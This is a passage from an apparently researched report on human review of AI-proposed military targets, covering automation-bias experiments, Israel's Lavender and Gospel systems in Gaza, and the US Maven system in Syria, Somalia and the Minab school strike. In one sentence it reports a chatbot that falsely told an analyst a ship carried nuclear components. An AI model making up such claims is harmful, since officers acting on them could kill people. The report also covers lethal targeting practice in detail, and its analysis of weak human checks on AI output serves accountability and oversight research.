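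Advice can also change how people weigh lives when there is no factual error to catch. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with a mission assistant, either a humanoid robot or a person. The cadets then faced five options in an invented war, ranging from losing all the soldiers and no civilians (about six million deaths) to losing all the civilians and no soldiers (about four million).

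After the cadets had chosen, the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 moved in that direction, and the share was almost the same for robot and human assistants. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. Sixteen ended with their original choice. Every cadet received both pieces of advice in the same order, so the study can't show how many would have changed their minds simply because someone asked again. The scenario also involved deaths on a scale far from anything a targeting officer decides. Still, a system that recommends a strike might influence an officer's view of what harm is excessive, and checking the facts in the file would not reveal that influence.

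### Why real reviews may go worse

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments gave their own answers before they saw any advice. An analyst who reviews a proposed target usually sees the proposal before forming their own judgement, which probably makes mistakes harder to catch. In the face-matching experiments of *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, participants' performance fell steeply when they were shown a wrong AI prediction. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that people are less likely to over-rely on wrong predictions if they decide for themselves first.

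Experts can make this mistake in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

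Other research on experts is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who knew little about the task and had an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three others with experts on realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. Expertise and a real interest in the outcome probably help. The radiologists were experts too, but they had just seen the system get ten cases in a row right.

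Accurate software gives reviewers long runs of sound proposals, and someone who has checked 99 of them may look less carefully at the hundredth. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Better software can still reduce the number of mistakes that get through. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers miss 8 per cent of them, eight get through. If only ten are wrong and inattentive reviewers miss half, five get through, but the reviewers then provide a smaller share of the protection.

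The order of a list can also direct a reviewer's attention. Fingerprint examiners often work from a list of possible matches that software has ranked by similarity. In an experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, researchers shuffled these lists before passing them on, and examiners still spent more time on the print at the top. The order of a target list may affect reviewers in the same way. They can look further down the list, but they can't consider what the system never shows them, which may include a better target or a reason not to strike at all. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from classic automation bias, in which a commander can see other plausible targets but gives the recommended one too much weight.

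In an experiment on detecting underwater threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms, though it did not worsen their detection performance with automatic cues. If the same happens in target review, asking tired analysts whether they are sure will be a poor way to catch false alarms.

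Officers also have careers to protect. A commander who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong may look negligent or reckless, while one who follows it can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* warns that this could let officers use AI to avoid personal accountability. The effect could depend on which mistakes superiors punish. Officers would have a reason to doubt the machine if their army investigated every civilian death but never asked why they let a target go, but they would have a reason to agree with it if the army judged them by how many strikes they carried out.

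### A thousand proposed targets

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers followed wrong proposals as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, 8.3 per cent of the time, they would approve about eight wrong targets. At the public's rate of 18.2 per cent, they would approve about 18. They would approve more from a less accurate list. In the hypothetical city of one million adults described earlier, 35 per cent of the names on the list belonged to civilians. Of 1,000 such names, 350 would be wrong, and reviewers would approve about 29 of those at the cadets' rate and 64 at the public's.

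Even these numbers are probably too low for reviewers like the cadets, because the two rates cover only people who gave up a right answer, not those who had already made the same mistake as the machine. The cadets got 23 per cent of the practice rounds wrong without any advice. If reviewers erred at that rate, they would agree from the start with about 23 of the 100 wrong proposals and change their answer to accept another eight, so about 31 would pass.

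These figures are not a reliable forecast for a real army. The researchers knew whether the aircraft in the experiment was friendly or hostile, but a proposed target may be a man whose role in an armed group is disputed, and no one may ever establish the answer. The advice in the experiment was wrong at random about half the time, whereas bad proposals in a target file should be rarer and more plausible. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to change their answers when no advice appeared. The 8.3 per cent therefore excludes errors such as an analyst failing to look for a kindergarten because the screen shows no warning.

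The artificial setting could also make people seem worse at catching mistakes than they are. A wrong answer in the laboratory harms no one, so participants have less reason to be careful. Real analysts may have colleagues, lawyers, other sources and much more than ten seconds. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their memory task does not resemble military procedures for detecting threats, so their reversal rates are weak evidence of how often a trained analyst with a map and a recording would reverse a judgement. Experienced officers might do better than the cadets, or they might become more used to agreeing with a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid-career and senior officers, and suggest testing teams.

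More time for review would help only if the army had enough reviewers. Reviewing 1,000 targets for thirty minutes each takes 500 hours, which is 50 ten-hour days for one officer or one such day for 50 officers. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. At half an hour per target, review would take 50 hours a year for the human-led process and 25 hours a day for the AI system. An army that buys the software without adding reviewers will have to leave targets waiting or shorten the reviews. According to Sharma (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, reviewers in Gaza reportedly sometimes checked only that a target was male, though Kahn and colleagues think reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect.

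None of the experiments shows how many more errors a reviewer would catch in thirty minutes than in one. The difference would depend on what the reviewer could do with the extra time. Half an hour is enough to have an Arabic speaker check a doubtful phrase, but if the file contains nothing about the bakery driver's deliveries, reading it again won't help.

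## Human review of AI-proposed targets in Gaza

The war in Gaza led to a public dispute over how long reviewers spend on each target and what they look for. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel began bombing the same day and used software to keep finding new targets. Officers who worked with that software have told reporters how they checked its proposals, but the military rejects central parts of their accounts. Most of the officers spoke anonymously because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

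### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes places to attack. Hundreds of algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite pictures and social networks and produce coordinates for suspected tunnels, rockets and other military sites, according to *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation. One algorithm looked for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the army's store of approved targets. A former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. The military announced in November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

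Lavender proposes people as targets, using the scores from 1 to 100 described earlier. Its reported inputs include phone locations, call records, payments, video footage and family ties. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak says in *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, that it uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, engineers give the program the records of a few confirmed militants and many unlabelled records of everyone else, and it scores people by how closely they resemble the confirmed militants. This training data contains no confirmed civilians, so it can't by itself show how often the program wrongly flags them.

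The program "Where's Daddy?" proposes when to attack. Officers enter the names of marked people, and the program tracks them and sends an alert when one of them seems to have entered his family's home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

All three are decision-support systems, since a person still has to approve the strike.

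### The account of six officers

The claims about "Where's Daddy?" and much of what outsiders know about Lavender come from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published that April by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. The Guardian's report, carried by Ednews, used the same six accounts, so it is not independent confirmation.

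Four of the six said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the total depended on the cut-off score. On days when too few people scored high enough, he said, the army lowered the cut-off for attacks.

The error rate of about 10 per cent comes from an internal check. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that Lavender was right in about 90 per cent of cases, and the army then allowed officers to adopt its lists wholesale. With a sample of 300 people, chance alone would probably shift the result by no more than three or four percentage points.

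A bigger problem is how the staff defined a correct identification. According to Abraham, they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's government and employed police and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, fewer than 90 per cent of the people flagged were lawful targets. Lowering the cut-off afterwards would have reduced that share further. If the 90 per cent figure is taken at face value, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly, though nobody has established how many of them the army attacked.

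Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds per target. He used the time to check that the target was a man, usually by voice, because the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women. The officers said that this was the only check required on junior targets before the army estimated civilian harm. This check could not detect what B. described as the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man, because the voice on the phone would still be male.

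B. did not think more human judgement would necessarily have been better. He had lost people himself, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Another officer argued that in wartime a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that the army had to accept the errors.

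According to the officers, the army preferred to attack these men at home because it could find them most easily there. Three said it used only unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones, and such bombs usually brought down the whole house. Hours could also pass between the alert and the strike. Abraham quotes an officer who knew a target was home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were inside.

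The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking programs some weeks later. The officers may have served in different units, or some may have misremembered.

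### The military's denial and later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Israel has also likened Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). But a spreadsheet that ranked people by how closely they resembled militants would raise the same questions as an AI system about who checks the names.

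A lecture given at Tel Aviv University in 2023 is hard to reconcile with the denial that any system predicts membership. The speaker, "Col. Yoav", headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Abraham obtained the footage and slides, and Israeli media had reported on the lecture at the time. The evidence that a scoring system existed therefore goes beyond anonymous testimony, but the lecture doesn't show how officers used the scores after October 2023.

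The IDF's and the officers' accounts could both be accurate on that question, because the IDF describes its directives while the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The broadest evidence about practice comes from a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units,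 it was enough that Lavender listed him. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The Washington Post found similar variation, with vetting of a proposed target taking anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Two people said that the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction before the war, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. Senior commanders could not easily make up for a weak check, because the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person.

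Kahn and colleagues base their doubts about seconds-long reviews on the Post's investigation. The review times it reported, from three minutes to five hours, suggest that 20 seconds was not the norm everywhere. But the Post also reported checks only that the target was male, and strikes with no check at all, which fits B.'s account. Some targets seem to have received hours of work and others almost none.

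Kahn and colleagues argue more convincingly that the army's use of Lavender reflected Israel's rules of engagement and the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. By B.'s account, officers stopped making more careful checks because the army had decided that being right nine times out of ten was good enough. A more diligent reviewer in his place could have examined each file more closely, but would still have been under instruction to treat Lavender's output as sufficient.

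Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock argue, in the netzpolitik.org interview and in a paper published in June 2026, that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. The strength of this argument depends largely on how much verification was feasible. Some units listened for evidence of military activity, which suggests that a real check was possible at least some of the time.

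Staffing figures also suggest that the shortest checks resulted partly from the pace commanders wanted. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers worked in the target centre around the clock early in the war. If half of them had each spent ten hours a day on reviews, they could have given each of the 37,000 marked people an hour in about 25 days. However, the soldiers had other work to do, and an hour might not have settled a difficult case.

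### How many civilians a strike could endanger

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the Israeli high command issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. Kingsley and colleagues reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers familiar with them. The military has acknowledged that its rules of engagement changed, so this is among the best-documented parts of the story.

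| Period | Civilians an officer could put at risk per strike | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gaza wars | Often none, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley and colleagues |
| 7 October 2023 | 20 | Military order reported by Kingsley and colleagues |
| First week, junior targets | 15 | One officer quoted by Abraham |
| After the first week, junior targets | 5, then higher again | The same officer |
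| From 5 November 2023, junior targets who posed no imminent threat | 10, or more with special permission | Military order reported by Kingsley and colleagues |

The figure of five does not appear in the orders that Kingsley and colleagues describe. It may have applied only briefly, or only in B.'s part of the army.

The limits rose steeply with the target's rank. Four officers told Kingsley and colleagues that senior generals or political leaders occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that would endanger more than 100 civilians. A source told Abraham that the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians in an attempt to kill one brigade commander, Ayman Nofal, whose location it knew only roughly. The IDF says it assesses the expected harm and military advantage of each strike individually and does not attack when the harm would be excessive.

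An order on 8 October also set a daily limit of 500 on the total number of civilians that strikes in Gaza could endanger. The high command removed that limit two days later, after which officers could approve any number of strikes, as long as they considered each one lawful.

A limit on civilian casualties protects people only if the army knows how many are in the building. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley and colleagues that officers routinely relied on a simple model. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. The model could not account for families crowding together or phones without power.

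On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a house on the edge of Gaza City, saying it was targeting a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. At the time of the strike there were 52 people in the house, according to two brothers who survived, and at least 42 of them died. If the model had estimated that 90% of the area's residents had left, its estimate for the house would have been 1.6 people, low enough to allow a strike even under a limit of two civilians.

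The mistake in such a case is in the arithmetic and can happen without advanced AI. A soldier told The Washington Post about a similar program that showed a green light when a building appeared to be no more than a quarter full. He said that without it, the army might have phoned people to see if they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate. Kingsley and colleagues report that American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November onwards.

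### Software, rules and the number of targets

The civilians killed in these strikes include people the software had wrongly marked and people who happened to be near a target. The second group could be much larger. One of Abraham's sources gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the army bombed 1,000 such houses, everyone inside died, and 10 per cent of the marked men were in fact civilians, the strikes would kill 100 wrongly marked men and 10,000 relatives and neighbours.

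If a perfect reviewer had stopped the 100 mistaken strikes, 1,100 civilians would have lived, but 9,000 would still have died beside correctly identified militants. If the army had then bombed 100 other militants' homes to keep the number of strikes the same, the reviewer would have saved only 100 civilians overall. A limit of five civilians per strike, with an accurate count of who was inside, would have prevented all 1,000 strikes. The numbers are invented apart from the household and the error rate, and not every real strike hit a home with the whole household inside, but the example supports the view that the accepted rules mattered more than the length of the review.

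The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, also suggests that the army's rules on warnings and risk to civilians mattered. In August 2014, the army telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before bombing it. Everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023, it dropped a guided bomb without warning on the building where he was visiting his siblings, killing him and 20 members of his family, according to his brother. Israel had known who he was for at least nine years, and the reported approval of Lavender's lists came more than a week after the strike. Between the two attacks, the army had made warnings optional and raised the number of civilians it would put at risk, although the 2014 warnings had also let the target escape.

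*'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), an article about their documentary of the same name, describes the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film draws on accounts from 24 soldiers who worked in intelligence or in directing fire, and on its Hebrew website the film-makers describe the deaths as policy, not error. The film adds witnesses, but it is less independent of the original Lavender investigation than the American newspapers' reporting is, because Abraham also wrote that investigation.

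Permissive rules have little effect if an army runs out of targets, and the air force went through much of its pre-war target bank within days, according to 11 officers and officials who spoke to Kingsley and colleagues. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that, about 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000, or about 430 a day. At the old rate of 50 new targets a year, the army would have needed 300 years to find that many.

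Ben Daniel concludes that Israel's leaders intended the killing but could not have carried it out on this scale without AI. That is hard to prove, because the army could have added analysts, accepted less evidence for each target or bombed without specific targets. In the same exchange, Netanyahu reportedly said, "I don't care about targets," and told the army to bring down buildings. One of Abraham's sources said that the army did bring down evacuated high-rises purely for deterrence. Ben Daniel's argument about procedure is stronger. The army's own rules required a target for every strike, and software supplied enough targets to make a mass bombardment look like thousands of separate legal decisions.

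The demand for targets came from people. B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring them more, and lowering the cut-off was one way to comply. Demand could also fall while the software remained available. Kingsley and colleagues report that Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. Over the same period, it tightened its rules and tried to save ammunition. Abraham's sources also mentioned American pressure and said that most homes were already damaged or destroyed, which left fewer addresses to track.

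Each cause multiplied the effect of the others, so it makes little sense to assign each one a percentage of the deaths. A list of 37,000 names would have produced few lawful strikes on family homes if the limit had been zero civilian deaths. If the list had instead held only a few dozen senior commanders, as in earlier wars, a limit of 20 would have applied to far fewer houses. The crude occupancy model also allowed strikes that even the loosened limits should have stopped.

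The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders can't fully test the reported claims without access to the systems. Access might not be enough if, as eleven officers told Kingsley and colleagues, the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. Abraham's sources said the military had also stopped checking whether junior targets were dead.

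## The US Maven system in Somalia, Syria and Iran

The US military began using AI to find targets almost six years before the war in Gaza. Outsiders know nearly as little about its effect on civilians as they do about the effect of AI targeting in Gaza. The name Maven covers both a programme and a platform. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Contractors trained algorithms on drone footage and other images to detect objects such as vehicles, a technique called computer vision. The Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, is the platform where staff view those detections alongside other intelligence and plan strikes. Google was Project Maven's first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars.

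Maven's algorithms once identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the algorithms were right less than 30 per cent of the time. Air Force Times took these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. They are too old to describe the software of 2026, but they are probably closer to the performance of what American troops had in Somalia and Syria.

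The military values Maven mainly for its speed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. The best-known claim comes from Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, who reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

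That comparison measures how many targets a cell can process but not how many are identified correctly. It also leaves out the analysts elsewhere who maintain the databases the cell relies on. If each cell had to prepare 1,000 targets, the old one would have had two people per target, and the new one would have one person per 50 targets.

In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. In July, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reported that Maven had supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target or only that staff planned the strike on its screen.

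### A vehicle in Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was pointed at the compound, and the people watching had missed the vehicle, but Maven's algorithms detected it. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm.

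The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi draws on.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it is unclear whether it also labelled the vehicle as hostile. If it did not, a test of the algorithm would count that night as a success. The men inside appear to have been civilians. If they were, the mistake was the commander's judgement about who was in the vehicle.

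Better detection can therefore put civilians in danger. If the software had also missed the vehicle, the men might have got home. A tool that finds more vehicles near a raid gives the commander more of them to judge, and most vehicles in a village belong to civilians. The same alert could have protected the men if it had led someone to follow them for a few minutes and see whether they drove away, though a commander with troops on the ground might not have felt able to wait.

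### Civilian harm in Somalia

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, the same month it reached Iraq and Syria. American special forces had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for over a decade, mostly against the insurgent group al-Shabaab. Engineers had trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the system's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Afghanistan, which made it a convenient place to experiment.

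Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived, and no evidence that the software had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The military keeps secret how many of its strikes Maven has aided, so outsiders can compare the years before and after its arrival but not strikes with and without AI.

Other things changed in Somalia at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of the country. US Africa Command's count of strikes also rose, from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If one civilian died for every five strikes, 35 strikes would kill seven civilians and 63 would kill about 13, even though each strike was no more dangerous. If AI had cut that rate by a quarter, 63 strikes would still have killed nine or ten. Monitoring groups may also have got better at learning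 of deaths in areas that al-Shabaab controls.

Counting deaths per strike, the obvious correction, could hide part of AI's effect. If Maven helped the Americans find more people to attack, it caused some of the extra strikes. The same problem arises in Gaza, where the supply of targets and the permissive rules each made the other more deadly. A better test would compare the number of strikes and the harm from each between units with and without Maven that operated under the same rules, but only the military has the records to do this.

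The Intercept published the same investigation under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The timing alone doesn't establish that AI caused the rise. But nothing in the public record from Somalia supports the claim by advocates of military AI that it makes strikes more accurate.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

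Counts of the dead differ. Airwars spent months checking open sources and established the names of 157 people, including 123 children, none older than 13, and 26 members of staff. It puts the total between 157 and 168, according to Associated Press figures in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN reporting carried by the television station KEYT. That is 45 more children and 20 fewer adults than Airwars has named. Airwars' count deserves the most weight because anyone can check its list of names.

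The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security notes were a lawful military target. The US database still listed the school building as military. But by 2017 the school appears to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

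An American analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in 2019, but the digital tool he or she used had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times and never updated its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 Congress's audit office pointed to long-standing faults.

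Two later checks could still have saved the school. One was vetting, an optional check by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. It is still unclear whether US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, asked for vetting.

The other was a final review of the target list, which Albergotti's sources said would normally have happened 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who saw anything odd could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite pictures in detail. But a reviewer had to become suspicious first, and someone looking only at an old picture of a naval compound had little reason to be.

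The fullest account of what went wrong came from Bloomberg on 18 September 2026. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg of a series of preventable failures, which Torpey summarises. Staff put the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. Work on target lists that had taken hours now took minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that pace left less time for further confirmation.

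The military had also removed many of the staff who worked on civilian harm. Their teams had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent across the department, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. ProPublica reports that Central Command refilled "a handful" of the lost posts to help with the Iran campaign.

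Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster and has reason to stress this, but O'Connor also lists ignored warnings among the reported causes. The account seems to conflict with Bloomberg's, in which users waited for warnings that Maven did not give. They could both be true if the warnings appeared in the database but Maven's users never saw them. If commanders did see warnings and went ahead, adding more warnings to the software would not have been enough.

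### Stale data or too much speed

Former officials blamed people from early on. Albergotti reported in March that analysts had overlooked the changes in the satellite pictures, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. His sources thought AI was unlikely to have made that error, since an internet search would have found the school. They also said the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound had been on file for years. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

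Critics reply that speed and volume removed the checks that would have caught the old entry. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on a target. He added that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence.

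The officials are right about where the error began. The false entry predated the Maven Smart System's use in Iran, and staff working entirely by hand would have started from the same database. Slow human reviews had already missed the school more than once. This slightly weakens the critics' case, because a few more days might have led only to another review of the same outdated information.

But the September reporting makes it hard to argue that AI had nothing to do with the strike. Bloomberg's sources had worked on the review, while Albergotti's were former officials and people who knew aspects of the campaign. According to the September reporting, Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and some users relied on Maven for a check that it did not perform. This is an error of omission, which the aircraft-identification experiments could not measure.

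Torpey mentions another case, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The model made up that information, whereas in Minab people had supplied the false information years earlier and the software put it on a new list.

After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. This supports part of each side's argument. Software can probably help with this kind of error, as the officials maintained, but Maven had not been set up to do so before the strike, in which more than 150 people died. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser who wanted the Pentagon to check its casualty estimates, told Newsweek that armed forces rarely ask for features to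 prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them." In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing work can make the same errors faster.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and commanders used the time that Maven saved to strike more targets when they could have examined each one more closely. They hit at least one target every 86 seconds on average that day. This rate is not evidence of how long anyone spent reviewing the school, which had been on a list long before, but it suggests how unwelcome a request for new pictures might have been on the eve of the attack.

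Judging that choice also means considering what the United States would have lost by waiting. By 8 April it had hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House tally in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. O'Connor cites Axios reporting that in July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war continued. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, little would have been lost by leaving one compound off the first day's strikes until someone had taken a new picture of it. Although surprise matters in an opening attack, and some targets would have moved or been emptied by the third day, a building would still have been there.

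### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon has not published its findings. By 11 March, less than two weeks after the strike, a preliminary inquiry had found that the United States was responsible and that Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. Central Command received the full findings in April. An official told CNN that further delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

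On 19 May Cooper told lawmakers that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July members of Congress publicly demanded the results, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. On 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor found that it had still not been released. Trump at first blamed Iran but has since said he doubts anybody will ever be able to say what happened.

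The delay limits how much anyone can conclude about Maven. Most of the evidence on its role comes from unnamed officials, and an official whose command failed to notice the school might have a reason to emphasize the software's role. Palantir has an interest in playing it down. Maven's records would help settle the matter if they show what users saw on the screen, how long they spent examining the site and whether any warning appeared.

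A United Nations fact-finding mission did not have those records, but on 17 September it said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the attacks on the school and a sports facility, and that both were war crimes, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target when it attacked the school. It also found that the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

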